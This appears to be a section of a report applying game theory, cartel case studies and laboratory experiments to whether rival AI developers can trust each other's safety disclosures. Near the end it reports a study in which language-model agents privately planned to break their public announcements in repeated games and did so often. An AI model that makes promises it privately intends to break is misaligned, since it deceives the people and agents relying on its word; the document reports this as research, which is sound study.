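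When the facts follow a pattern over time, the order of the messages can expose some swaps. Renault and colleagues give an example in which the true state moves one step each period around a circle of five. A sender who swaps two of the states in her reports keeps the totals right, but sooner or later she reports an impossible jump. A receiver who checks each step can then ignore her reports from then on, which deters the swap if the gain from it is not too large. By analogy, a rival might be suspicious if a developer's reported scores on a dangerous capability fell sharply for one version of a model and recovered in the next. The rival could also compare reports from several developers.

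A more basic difficulty is that the receiver in these models knows how often each state should occur, whereas nobody knows what share of new AI models should show a dangerous capability. That share presumably rises as AI models improve, so a rival that hears more warnings than last year cannot tell whether the developer is exaggerating or the technology has become more dangerous.

Counting also takes a long time. A developer that reports once a quarter would need 25 years to fill a block of 100 reports. Reporting more often would not solve this, because the facts would change less between reports. For this reason, Renault and colleagues warn that extreme patience is not the same as frequent contact. They also find that their result generally fails if the facts being reported never change. Whether a particular training method is inherently dangerous is one such fact. It has a single answer,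 so a rival has nothing to count. Counting is better suited to routine results than to rare warnings.

### Why a rival may forgive a lie

The worked example at the start assumed that a rival stops cooperating for good once it discovers a lie. But stopping usually hurts the rival too, so the two may agree to start again, and a developer that expects this has less reason to avoid lying. In the first row of the earlier table, the liar's expected loss from a permanent break is 4.5. If the rival resumes cooperating after five periods, the expected loss falls to about 1.84 and the lie becomes worthwhile. To deter it, the rival would have to withhold cooperation for at least six periods.

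Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, asked how much honesty is possible when both sides can reconsider a punishment. They start with the strategy behind the saying "Fool me once, shame on you", in which the receiver trusts the sender until her first lie and ignores her from then on. If the parties are patient enough, this can be an equilibrium with full honesty. But after a lie, both would often be better off returning to honest talk. Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore require that an agreement never lead to a situation in which both sides would prefer to switch to another part of the same agreement. The receiver must therefore do at least as well while punishing as he did before the lie.

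That requirement rules out the receiver's best outcome, in which he always hears the truth and uses it entirely for his own benefit. A punishment would have to leave him just as well off, so he would have to keep believing the sender and acting on what she said, and she would not be punished. Kivinen and Kuzmics proved that if the two sides' interests conflict even slightly, the receiver falls short of this best outcome by a definite amount, however patient both sides are. Their proof assumes, among other things, that the receiver's best action is different in each situation.

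One of their examples translates easily to AI. Suppose a technique is hazardous one time in three. The rival scores 1 if it holds back from a hazardous technique or goes ahead with a harmless one, and 0 otherwise. The developer scores 1 whenever the rival holds back. The rival would average 2/3 with no information and 1 if the developer were fully honest, but an agreement that survives renegotiation can give it at most 5/6.

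At that limit, the developer tells the truth. The rival follows its reports three quarters of the time and otherwise holds back whatever the developer says, which pleases the developer. If the developer lies, the rival switches to following its reports half the time and otherwise going ahead whatever the developer says. The rival still averages 5/6, so it has no reason to forgive. The developer averaged 1/2 before the lie and can get no more than that afterwards, even by warning every time. If the rival tried to keep more than 5/6, the developer would do better to lie and accept the punishment.

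The rival rewards honesty by sometimes being more cautious than it would like, much as the receiver in Wilson and Vespa's experiment paid a rent. The parties can also reach a similar compromise less openly if the developer exaggerates a little and the rival pretends to believe it.

Renegotiation reduces the value of honest talk but doesn't eliminate it. In the Crawford–Sobel model, a single message is useless once the sender's bias reaches 0.25. Kivinen and Kuzmics find that in repeated dealings, very patient parties who can renegotiate can still cut the receiver's average loss by nearly 80%, however large the bias. But they assume that the truth comes out after every round, and rival AI developers can count on much less than that.

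Forgiveness is less of a problem when the punishment benefits the punisher. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a party that has cheated can make amends by cooperating for a while as the other defects. The injured party gains from this, so it has no reason to end the punishment early. Kivinen and Kuzmics also give an example in which the receiver can hurt a lying sender without losing anything himself, and full honesty survives. A developer that caught a competitor lying might come close to this by telling the competitor's customers, since it would lose little and might win business. However, a company that profits from such accusations also has a reason to make false ones.

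## How rivals can test reports by comparing them

Competitors who work under the same conditions can test each other's reports by comparing them. If two companies' reports usually agree when both behave well, a mismatch is a warning sign, even though neither can check the other's directly. The best-documented examples come from cartels, groups of firms that agree, usually in secret, to keep prices high or divide up a market. Each member gains by breaking the agreement unnoticed, so each has good reason to doubt what the others say.

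Many cartels operate under private monitoring, in which each member sees only its own noisy evidence of what the others did. When firms negotiate prices separately with each customer, a firm knows its own sales but not its rivals' prices or sales. If its sales fall, a rival may have undercut it, or customers may have bought less.

### How a secret price cut shows up in the reports

Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna showed in 2016 how two firms in this position can catch price cuts by telling each other about their sales. The method works if the firms' sales move together more closely when both charge the same price than when one secretly charges less. In *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (2019), they extended the argument to any number of parties and to other kinds of cooperation.

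The numbers below are illustrative. Each month, each firm's sales are higher or lower than it would expect at the price it charges.

| | Both high | Both low | One high, one low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms keep to the agreed price | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% |
| One firm secretly undercuts the other | 30% | 34% | 36% |

Suppose a rival's price cut raises the undercut firm's share of months with low sales only from 50% to 54%. The firm can hardly detect the cut from that. If it started a price war after every low month, it would punish an honest rival almost as often as a cheating one. But the share of months in which one firm's sales are high and the other's are low rises from 5% to 36%. The firms can therefore announce at the same moment whether their sales were high or low, and start a price war if the announcements differ.

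A cheating firm wants its announcement to match its rival's, because a mismatch can start a price war. When both firms charge the agreed price, a firm can predict its rival's announcement from its own sales with 95% accuracy, but cutting its price weakens that link. The cheating firm's announcement differs from its rival's 36% of the time if it tells the truth, 46% if it always says "low", and 54% if it always says "high". Telling the truth is therefore its best option, though its risk of a price war is still about seven times an honest firm's. An honest firm has no reason to lie either, since lying would raise its risk of a mismatch from 5% to 95%.

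Awaya and Krishna measure how well parties can monitor each other by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probability of each outcome the others might see when one party changes its behaviour. In the example, the distance is only 0.04 if the undercut firm looks at its own sales, but 0.31 if both firms' sales are looked at together.

They prove that for any given high discount factor, meaning a fixed high level of patience, parties who talk can do better than silent ones could, under certain conditions. Each party's own evidence must be so poor that cooperation fails without talk. The parties' evidence must also agree strongly when everyone cooperates and less when someone does not, and the parties must know how often it should agree. If cheating makes the evidence agree more, talk may not help, as one of their examples shows. They hold patience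 fixed because Sugaya had shown in 2015 that extremely patient parties can cooperate without talking in very general settings.

In *Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Awaya (2021) gives numbers for a simpler case. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 a year and mutual defection gives 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and its victim gets −1. The interest rate is 5%. Each player privately receives a signal about once in five years regardless of how either behaves, so neither can learn about the other's conduct from its own signals alone. But the two players' signals fail to match only once in 100 years if both cooperate, and once in ten years if either defects. Communication lets the players get about 0.89 each, instead of the 0 they get by always defecting without it, provided that they can change their behaviour at short intervals. Even a defector does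 best to report a signal it has received, because there is a 75% chance that the other player has received one too.

False alarms account for the missing 0.11. With these numbers, a mismatch must end cooperation for good about five times in eight to deter defection, and some of those mismatches occur even though both players cooperated. If cooperating players' signals failed to match once in 50 years instead of once in 100, the payoff would fall to 0.75. At once in 40 years, Awaya's condition for cooperation would no longer hold.

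### When an honest report costs money

Many real cartels tied payments to firms' sales reports. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, describe a common pattern in which each firm has a sales quota, reports its sales and compensates the others if it exceeds its quota. The payments discourage price cuts, but they also give firms a reason to hide sales.

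In a simplified version, each of five firms pays $80 for every ton it reports selling, and the other four split the money equally. A firm that takes a ton of business from a rival pays $80 and loses the $20 it would have received if the rival had made the sale. It therefore sets its price as if each ton cost $100 more to make, which keeps prices high. But a firm can save $80 by leaving a ton out of its report.

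If the firms knew how much customers had bought in total, they could detect a false report by comparing that figure with the sum of their reported sales. A shortfall would prove that somebody had lied, though not who, and the threat of a price war would deter lying. Harrington and Skrzypacz deal with the harder case in which total demand varies and nobody observes it. In their model, the cartel is more likely to collapse when its members report lower total sales. If a firm saves $80 for each ton it hides, and the cartel's survival is worth $10 million to it, each hidden ton must raise the chance of collapse by at least 0.0008 percentage points to deter lying. At that rate, hiding 1,000 tons would save the firm $80,000 but raise its chance of losing $10 million by 0.8 percentage points, an expected loss of $80,000.

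This arrangement sometimes punishes honest firms. When customers really do buy little, the risk of collapse rises although nobody has lied. If that happens too often, the cartel is worth so little that its members no longer fear losing it. In the simplest version of the model, patient firms can avoid this problem if

average total sales / (maximum total sales − average total sales) > number of firms − 1.

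For five firms, average sales must therefore be above 80% of the maximum. Harrington and Skrzypacz think such conditions are plausible for the commodities that cartels usually sell, because unexpected changes in demand for them are probably small.

They also note that a firm can prove a sale with an invoice but cannot prove that it made no other sales, much as an AI developer cannot prove that it has reported every test or incident.

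Spector (2020), in *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion*, asks why cartels exchange unverifiable monthly reports when reliable figures will come out anyway. In several cartels, those figures arrived about a year later, through audits, company accounts or trade statistics. A firm accused of cutting its price can blame an unusual change in demand, but a firm that misstated its sales can't use that excuse once the true figures are public. The threat of a price war is therefore enough to keep reports truthful, so firms never have to start one over a false report.

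The firms can act on the early reports immediately. One that has sold more than its share sells less for a while so that the others can catch up. Without early reports, they would notice the imbalance much later and might need a price war to deter cheating, even though some imbalances arise without cheating. Spector proved that in some markets, firms can sustain near-monopoly prices in every period only if they talk. The model relies on a very specific pattern of demand and assumes that the late figures are accurate, although an accurate total for the whole market would be enough. The firms must also be patient enough to fear a price war that may be a year away.

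### What happened in real cartels

Five producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, fixed prices worldwide. According to the European Commission, they also exchanged information to support their sales quotas from at least July 1990 to June 1995. Harrington and Skrzypacz write that each company telephoned or mailed its sales to Kanji Mimoto of Ajinomoto, the largest of the five, who prepared monthly "scorecards". A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from those that had sold less.

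Some of the reports were false. Ajinomoto, which compiled everyone's figures, hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, just under 5% of its worldwide quota for 1992. Another member, Cheil, told the Commission that it had given the others misleading figures, though a company under investigation may want to seem less committed to the cartel than it was. Harrington and Skrzypacz nevertheless judge that the agreement was largely successful, so it seems to have survived a moderate amount of lying.

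The citric acid cartel of 1991 to 1995 had similar arrangements. An executive of Hoffmann-La Roche collected the monthly figures, Swiss auditors checked them, and each member's production stayed very close to the plan. After a meeting in November 1991, one company had to buy 7,000 tons from another, and apparently did. However, Hoffmann-La Roche added its own figures after seeing everyone else's, which would defeat a test based on comparison because whoever reports last can choose a figure that fits. The auditors may have made up for this. Few cartels used auditors, and Harrington and Skrzypacz know of no documented case of a purely American cartel doing so.

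Members of the carbonless paper cartel seem to have reported their sales honestly, with no documented role for payments or auditors. The Commission later compared the sales figures exchanged at one meeting with the real ones and found them accurate. Other cartels had partial checks. Spector notes that makers of copper plumbing tubes could test some reports against import statistics, which reliably indicated production in countries with a single producer, such as Belgium.

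These cases fit the models fairly well, but they do not show that comparison kept the members honest. Harrington and Skrzypacz found little evidence that cartels discussed when they would break up, so their model assumes that members understood the threat that keeps them honest. The evidence also comes from cartels that the authorities caught, partly with the members' help. For example, Ajinomoto offered in July 1996 to help prove that the lysine cartel had existed, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

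Genesove and Mullin (1999), in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, studied a trade association of American sugar refiners that operated from 1928 to 1936, using the private notes of Louis Place, an executive at one of the refiners. The Institute banned secret discounts but did not set prices or quotas. It collected figures on production, deliveries and, for a time, sales, and passed most of them on only as totals. A refiner could use these totals to work out its market share, and suspect secret discounts if that share fell.

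Refiners who did not want to share a figure generally refused to report it. Genesove and Mullin found only one case of deliberate misreporting. In January 1930, two refiners admitted that they had counted some contracts with the grocery chain A&P as ready for delivery, although they knew A&P's instructions were dummies it meant to cancel. A competitor, National, had refused the same kind of instructions from A&P and had evidence of what the others were doing. National threatened to stop reporting its own contracts, and resumed a week later on the understanding that everyone would report honestly.

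National could catch the lie because it dealt with the same customer. Genesove and Mullin suggest that lies were rare partly because refiners could also learn about each other from brokers and from purchases of raw sugar. In their view, a false figure would have had to be consistent with all of that information. The Institute never audited the figures for production, deliveries or sales. Place's notes would not mention a lie that nobody discovered, so there may have been more than one.

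The exchange of sales figures failed because the biggest refiners would not take part. The American Sugar Refining Company had about a quarter of the market, and its president said its sales were nobody else's business. Small refiners would have learned much more about the market from its figures than it would have learned from theirs. The Institute began sending sales statistics only to companies that reported their own, but this did not win over the largest refiners. Other refiners then left because they were giving more information than they got. By May 1930 only four southern refiners still took part, and the Institute stopped collecting sales figures. An AI developer with a clear lead in safety testing might see as little benefit in an exchange with its rivals.

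### What could take the place of sales in AI safety

None of these papers is about AI safety disclosures, so applying them to AI is an inference. To compare reports, developers would need an event that affects several of them at once, as a change in demand affects every firm in a market.

Developers could compare their reports of attacks. An attacker who finds a weakness shared by several developers' models may try it on all of them, and attempts to copy models through mass queries could also leave similar traces at several companies. Suppose four developers report the same attack in the same month and a fifth reports nothing. The fifth may have escaped the attack, failed to look for it or kept quiet about it, and its rivals have reason to ask which. If a security firm had announced that the attack hit all five, the rivals would know that the fifth had not escaped. Their position would then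 be similar to that of cartel members who all know total demand.

Tests for a common hazard are closer to an example Awaya and Krishna mention, in which parties gather information about an unknown fact and each can make an effort or leave the work to others. Effort makes a party's findings more accurate, so careful parties' findings agree more often. Two developers might similarly test whether a new training technique makes models dangerous. Comparing their results would give some evidence of how carefully they tested, as well as whether they reported truthfully.

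Suppose a careful test gives the right answer 95% of the time and a careless one 60%, and the two developers' errors are independent. The table shows how often their reports would differ.

| Share of techniques that are hazardous | Both test carefully | One tests carelessly | One never tests and always says "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.5% | 41% | 50% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 41% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.5% | 41% | 5.9% |

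When half of all techniques are hazardous, careful testing is the best way to avoid a mismatch. When only one in 20 is hazardous, a developer can do just as well by testing nothing and always reporting "safe", and when one in 100 is hazardous, it does better that way. A developer whose careful test did find a hazard would then face a mismatch about 80% of the time if it reported the result, so the scheme would punish it for a justified warning. Awaya's model avoids this problem by assuming that if one player receives a signal, the other probably has too. For rare hazards, developers would need a different rule, such as treating a long run of "safe" reports as suspicious. That is closer to Harrington and Skrzypacz's cartel, which becomes more likely to collapse when reported sales are low, but developers would need a good idea of how many hazards to expect.

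Spector's argument could apply to tests of a model that its developer intends to release. The developer might tell rivals privately what it found, and they could test the public version a few months later. If they were sure to discover a false report, they could trust the early results and start work on a shared hazard before the release. But the developer may change the model or its safeguards before then, so it could blame any discrepancy on those changes. A cartel member that reported false sales figures did not have that excuse.

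Comparison also fails for events that only one company could have seen, such as a theft by an employee or a model misbehaving on an internal system. A rival has no evidence to compare with the report, and it cannot infer anything from the absence of similar incidents at its own company. These may also be the incidents that a developer is most tempted to hide.

Even for shared hazards, developers may have too few reports to compare. In the example, two careful developers who compare four tests have about a 5% chance of disagreeing at least twice. If one of them is careless, the chance is 54%, so developers who treated two disagreements as evidence of carelessness would miss nearly half of such cases. With 12 tests, developers who required at least four disagreements would wrongly suspect a careful pair 2% of the time and detect a careless developer 80% of the time. Cartels exchanged sales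 figures every month or even every week, but developers may take years to accumulate 12 comparable tests of major hazards. A mismatch between two developers also would not show which of them was at fault, although with three or more, the odd one out would be suspected.

Honest developers can report different results because their test methods differ, just as OpenAI's and SecureBio's virology results for o3 differed. If such differences are common, developers can learn little from a mismatch. They could agree to use the same test, but if it has a flaw, they will all get the same wrong answer. Careless developers who run only a cheap public test might even agree with each other more than careful ones who design their own, in which case agreement would be a bad sign. Developers would therefore need to measure the same hazard with comparable methods that do not share the same errors.

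Rivals would also have to report without seeing each other's answers. AI companies usually publish at different times, so one can copy another's earlier conclusion. They could avoid this by exchanging encrypted results and unlocking them on an agreed date.

Finally, developers have no equivalent of the lysine that a cartel member had to buy when it exceeded its quota. Making a developer compensate its rivals for reporting more incidents than they did would give it a reason to hide incidents. After a mismatch, it might instead owe them extra tests or more detailed data, if they had all agreed to this beforehand. Otherwise, the rivals' main response would be to stop sharing, as National threatened to do in 1930. That threat worked because the refiners wanted National's figures and its help in enforcing contracts. A similar threat would have little effect on a developer that learned nothing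 useful from its rivals.

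## How a record of statements changes what a rival believes

Threats and comparisons are ways to deal with a developer that would lie if it benefited from lying. A rival may also ask whether the developer is that kind of company. Some companies might tell the truth even when the honesty condition fails, because their leaders have scruples or their employees would leak a lie. Others may be opportunists, which tell the truth only while it benefits them. Trust, in this sense, is a rival's belief about which kind of company is speaking, and the rival can revise that belief whenever it learns that an earlier statement was true or false.

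### Learning from confirmed statements

Suppose a rival considers a developer equally likely to be honest or an opportunist. An honest developer always tells the truth, while an opportunist does so 80% of the time. When the rival confirms a first statement, it can revise its belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The probability that the developer is honest rises from 0.5 to

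0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.56.

After *n* confirmed truths in a row, the rival's probability that the developer is honest is 1/(1 + 0.8ⁿ). A single proven lie reduces it to zero, because honest developers in this example never say anything false. The table shows how much this probability depends on how often opportunists tell the truth.

| Confirmed truths in a row | Opportunist truthful 80% of the time | 95% of the time | Always |
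|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

A true statement is evidence of honesty only if an opportunist might have lied at that point. If opportunists never lie about small matters, as in the last column, they build up the same record as honest developers. Ten accurate reports of minor incidents then give a rival no evidence about whether the developer would admit to a serious one.

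The rival most needs to know whether a developer is honest when every opportunist would lie, because the chance of hearing the truth is then just the chance that the developer is honest. On a routine matter in the 80% example, the rival can expect the truth nine times in ten even without a record. If relying on a false reassurance would harm the rival 20 times as much as relying on a true one would help it, the rival should want to be about 95% sure that the developer is honest, which takes 14 confirmed true statements. A developer that makes one statement a quarter, half of which its rivals can later confirm, would need seven years to build that record.

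A company's leadership can also change. Suppose there is a 5% chance before each statement that new leaders take over, and a 50% chance that new leaders are opportunists. The rival's confidence in the company then levels off at about 90%, however long the clean record, so it never reaches 95%.

### Saving a lie for when it matters most

An opportunist that understands how rivals learn has a reason to tell the truth. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. People can show that they are reliable only through their behaviour, so they become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. Sobel used this to explain why long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts. But the theory also covers a hostile adviser, who gains trust by telling the truth and then lies when enough is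 at stake.

German intelligence seems to have followed this plan in the Second World War, after it took control of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network. *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2020) recounts that the Germans kept the network's radio transmissions going and at first sent accurate and important information, presumably so that Moscow would believe a false report at a key moment.

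Ettinger and Jehiel worked out how such a plan should go in a game of 20 periods. Each period, a sender learns whether a fact is 0 or 1 and sends a message about it. The receiver picks a number between 0 and 1, earns more the closer it is to the truth, and then learns the truth. One sender in five is honest, and the others want the receiver to be as wrong as possible. Everyone knows that the fifth period counts five times as much as any other. The table shows the equilibrium for a receiver who has not yet caught a lie. The belief in the second column is calculated from Ettinger and Jehiel's figures by Bayes' rule.

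| Period | Belief that the sender is honest | Chance that the next message is a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 39% |
| 2 | 33% | 31% |
| 3 | 47% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 8% |
| 5 (key period) | 65% | 35% |

By the fifth period, the receiver is more confident than ever that the sender is honest, but he should trust the next message much less than the previous one, because any hostile sender who has told the truth until now will lie this time.

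Only about 14% of hostile senders hold out that long in equilibrium. If most of them did, receivers would be suspicious in the key period and the lie would achieve little. Receivers would also believe the truthful messages hostile senders sent in the first four periods, which would cost those senders money. More hostile senders wait if the key period counts ten times as much (18%). Fewer wait if only one sender in ten is honest (7.5%), because a clean record is then less valuable and less worth faking.

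This receiver knows when the key period is coming, but a rival AI developer might not. A developer would probably know before anyone else that it had trained an unusually dangerous or valuable model, and its statement about that model could look as routine as its previous ten. Unless the stakes rise suddenly, rivals can limit the damage by relying on a developer's statements only a little more each time, so that an opportunist is tempted to deceive them while the rivals still have little to lose.

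### How honest mistakes give a liar cover

In Sobel's setting and in the first example above, a single lie exposes the liar, but this no longer holds when honest people can be wrong. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to company insiders and market "gurus" whose private information is imperfect. When one of their forecasts turns out to be false, investors cannot tell whether it was a lie or a mistake. An opportunist can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

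The earlier example shows how much test errors weaken a false statement as evidence of dishonesty. Suppose that any developer's safety tests give the wrong answer 5% of the time, and that an opportunist still reports its result truthfully 80% of the time and otherwise reports the opposite. An honest developer's statements are then correct 95% of the time and an opportunist's 77%. After ten correct statements, the rival's belief that the developer is honest is 0.89. One false statement lowers it to 0.64, and eight more correct ones restore it. If honest developers never erred, one false statement would lower it to zero. If the tests are wrong 20% of the time, a false statement after ten correct ones lowers the belief only from 0.84 to 0.76, and three more correct ones restore it.

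These figures are for a rival whose estimate of how often opportunists lie stays fixed. A rival that noticed a false statement every few quarters might well revise that estimate. Even then, it would need a long record to tell a liar from a developer with poor tests, which would give an opportunist a reason to prefer poor tests.

Benabou and Laroque conclude that where truthfulness is hard to verify, markets may need restrictions on trading by insiders. If nobody can reliably catch a lie, it may be easier to reduce what the liar gains. For AI developers, this would mean considering what a company stands to gain from a safety statement, as well as how accurate its past statements were.

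### When a patient sender gains from keeping its word

With pledges, a company can build a reputation on a simpler record, namely whether it did what it said it would. *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) models a firm that meets a new customer each period. The firm privately learns whether its costs are high or low and announces whether it will provide high or low quality. The customer then decides whether to buy, knowing only this announcement and whether the firm kept its word in the past. An honest firm chooses its promises strategically but keeps them whenever it can. An opportunistic firm makes whatever promises suit it and breaks them when that suits it better.

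In their example, the firm earns 1 from selling high quality when its costs are low and loses 1 when they are high. Low and high costs are equally likely, so a firm known for always providing high quality would earn nothing on average, while one known for keeping its word would average 1/2, because it can promise high quality only when costs are low and otherwise announce low quality and sell nothing. By analogy, an AI developer known for keeping its word could say openly that it will not delay a particular release, and rivals would still believe its next promise to delay one.

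Distrust does not last if the firm keeps its promises. The customer gains 2 from high quality and loses 3 from low quality, so she buys only if she thinks the firm at least 60% likely to deliver. If she refuses, she must think it more than 40% likely to break its word, so a kept promise raises her belief that the firm is honest by at least two thirds. Setting aside for now what the promise itself suggests about the firm, customers who begin by thinking it only 10% likely to be honest can refuse to believe it at most four times.

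But a promise can be a bad sign. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in an earlier version of the paper, describe an equilibrium in which customers think that only an opportunist would promise high quality. Honest firms therefore never promise it, customers never see such a promise kept, and the firm earns nothing however patient it is. This equilibrium disappears if firms sometimes have no choice about what they deliver. A contractor may be too ill to do good work, or a regulator's inspection may force a firm to deliver high quality. Honest firms then promise high quality at least occasionally, so customers cannot dismiss everyone who promises it. With a 1% chance of each kind of constraint, a very patient firm is sure to earn at least 0.46 out of a possible 0.5.

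The firm must also usually know what it can deliver when it makes the promise. Lincoln Electric, an example in the 2022 paper, promised in 1992 to share its domestic profits with its workers, but losses at newly acquired foreign operations then wiped out the surplus. An AI developer that pledges a safety measure before knowing whether the measure is feasible may also fail to deliver, and each such failure makes an honest developer look more like an opportunist.

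It is doubtful how far this result applies to rival developers. The customers in the model see only whether past promises were kept. If they can also see what the firm promised and did, an opportunistic firm has to make the same promises as an honest one, and in one example it may earn 1.75 instead of nearly 2. Rivals usually see a developer's public pledges in full. Fudenberg and colleagues also show that their guarantee fails if customers care about the hidden fact and not just about what the firm does. A rival deciding how cautious to be cares how dangerous a technique is. A reputation for reporting facts truthfully, without promises about conduct, also does not guarantee the firm a good outcome.

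Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, studies how well senders who report facts can do at best. Suppose an investment is good one time in four. The sender earns 1 whenever the receiver invests, but incurs a psychological cost for each lie. Receivers do not know how large this cost is, though they see afterwards whether each recommendation was right. A patient sender known to have no such cost could average at most 0.25, which is what he would get by always telling the truth. If receivers think his cost might be as high as 0.8, the same sender can average up to about 0.47.

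A less scrupulous sender can alternate between lying and rebuilding trust. In the equilibrium that Pei constructs, even the sender most reluctant to lie sometimes does, so a lie only partly damages the other senders' reputations, and they can repair them by telling the truth. A sender with no scruples could therefore have a mostly accurate record with a few lies in it. For a company, the equivalent of a person's reluctance to lie might be employees who would resign if asked to mislead.

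An unscrupulous sender can be worse off if receivers think he might be extremely honest. Some senders have scruples just strong enough to outweigh the gain from lying. If they can pass for someone even more honest, telling the truth benefits them more, so they have less reason to lie. Unscrupulous senders then have fewer chances to lie without standing out.

### What people do in the laboratory

Laboratory subjects tend to tell more of the truth than theory predicts for a single message. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, tested the Crawford–Sobel model. They found that senders conveyed less as their interests moved away from the receivers', as the model predicts, and that average earnings were close to those in its most informative equilibrium. But senders conveyed more information than the model predicts, and receivers relied on the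 messages more. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, describe much the same pattern across 25 years of experiments.

*Preferences vs. strategic thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) suggests that strategy, rather than conscience, may explain this honesty. In the experiment, the vast majority of truthful messages were also the sender's best choice given her beliefs. People who tell the truth because they expect to benefit may stop when they no longer expect to. Conscience would be a more reassuring explanation, since a company's employees have consciences too.

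Repeated dealings with the same partner did little by themselves to increase honesty in Wilson and Vespa's investment game. Senders called a bad investment good about 79% of the time when they met a new partner each round and 68% when they kept the same one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Senders who kept the same partner also tended to become less honest as a game went on. In the last eight games, they admitted bad news 40% of the time in the first round but much less often after that.

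Earnings help explain why. Among strangers, a sender who admitted a bad investment in the first round earned about 42% less over the whole game than one who lied. In lasting pairs, the honest sender earned only about 4% less, so repetition removed most of the penalty for honesty but did not make it more profitable than lying. Among pairs that could chat beforehand, those that mentioned rewarding honest bad news with a partial investment were about 50 percentage points more likely to invest fully in every good case.

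Ettinger and Jehiel tested whether receivers can detect a sender who tells the truth at first so that a later lie will be believed. Their 417 subjects, mostly undergraduates in Paris, played the 20-period game described above, with computers as the honest senders. In the main version, receivers knew that human senders lied about half the time overall but did not know what those senders were paid for. About 28% of human senders told the truth for four periods and lied in the fifth, twice the predicted share. They earned 361 points over the first five periods, compared with 292 for senders who lied earlier.

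The lie worked because most receivers did not become more cautious in the fifth period, which was the key one. After four truths, receivers acted on average as if the chance of a lie were about 29%, when it was above 50%. Of the receivers who had heard only truths, 57% never lowered their trust in the sender, even in the key period. Only 24% grew more trusting at first and then became wary in the fifth period, and they earned 695 points, compared with 615 for the others.

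Ettinger and Jehiel think the trusting receivers applied the average rate of lying to every period. After four truths, someone who reasons this way concludes that the sender is 80% likely to be a computer and that there is only a 10% chance of a lie. The mistake is easy to make. The Bayes' rule example at the start of this section also assumes that an opportunist is equally likely to lie whatever the stakes.

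Companies may be more or less likely than these students to misjudge a rival's statements. The students earned about €15 each and decided alone within minutes, while a developer has far more at stake and can pay people to doubt its competitors' statements. A developer also usually needs several employees to go along with a lie, and any of them might object. Experience probably helps too, since receivers who knew the senders' motives learned something after playing the game more than twice. But the students learned the truth after every period, which developers do not, and rivals may get only one chance to judge a statement about a decisive advance. The experiments are better evidence that companies should guard against this mistake than of how often they would make it.

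### Language models that planned to break their word

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also ran such games, with AI models as the players. Groups of five agents, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, played ten rounds of six standard games. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then chose its action. All the agents then saw what everyone had announced and done, and rated how much they trusted each other.

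In the diner's dilemma, one of the games, the players split a restaurant bill equally. Each does better by ordering the expensive dish, but all would do better if everyone ordered the cheap one. When all five agents were GPT-5.2, they broke 97% of their announcements in this game, but only 15% in a game where the reward depends on the least effort anyone makes. Claude's rate ranged from zero to 62% across the six games, and Llama's from 10% to 99%. In the games with the most broken announcements, the agent's private plan already contained the deviation more than 90% of the time.

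Agents sometimes broke their announcements in ways that benefited everyone. In the diner's dilemma, groups of Llama agents usually announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. A rival that only counts broken announcements would not distinguish these cases from betrayals.

Repeating the games had no consistent effect on how often agents broke their announcements. In the diner's dilemma, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that, while GPT agents broke at least 90% throughout. In another game, where one player must accept a loss for the whole group, the share of announcements GPT agents broke rose from 10% to more than 30%.

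Mixed groups did worst when the models treated announcements differently. A single Llama agent tended to act on what the others announced, while GPT and Claude agents did not treat their own announcements as binding. In the diner's dilemma, a Llama agent grouped with four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The gap lasted from the first round to the tenth. Companies could have a milder version of this problem if one reads "we intend to delay" as a commitment and another means it as a forecast.

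These results are weak evidence of how often a company would lie. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for other conditions, and note that a written plan may not reflect how a model reached its choice. Each agent was also instructed to maximise its own outcome and asked separately what it would do and what it would say, which may have encouraged it to treat the two as unrelated. The study is more relevant to developers that might one day let AI agents exchange reports or negotiate on their behalf.

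Its most useful result for human companies may come from games of the diner's dilemma between Claude and GPT agents. In the first round, both promised about 90% of the time to order the cheap dish, but ordered the expensive one. By the fourth, both truthfully announced that they would order the expensive dish. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, but their earnings did not change. A developer could likewise build a perfect record for honesty by truthfully announcing, each time, that it does not intend to slow down.

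## Whether a rival's warning of danger can be believed

A developer that wants to slow down without falling behind needs its competitors to slow down too, so it has a reason to warn them that AI is becoming dangerous. But a developer that only wants to hold its competitors back can give the same warning. A competitor therefore has to judge the developer's motive as well as the danger.

### Two labs with private warning systems

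*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, starts from the observation that a race can make warnings look manipulative. It models two competing AI labs, each with a private early warning system. Each lab decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to disclose its warning evidence to the other.

One result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its history. The labs keep their risk threshold for acting too high because they fear losing their position in the race, so even compelling warnings fail to trigger coordinated safety action.

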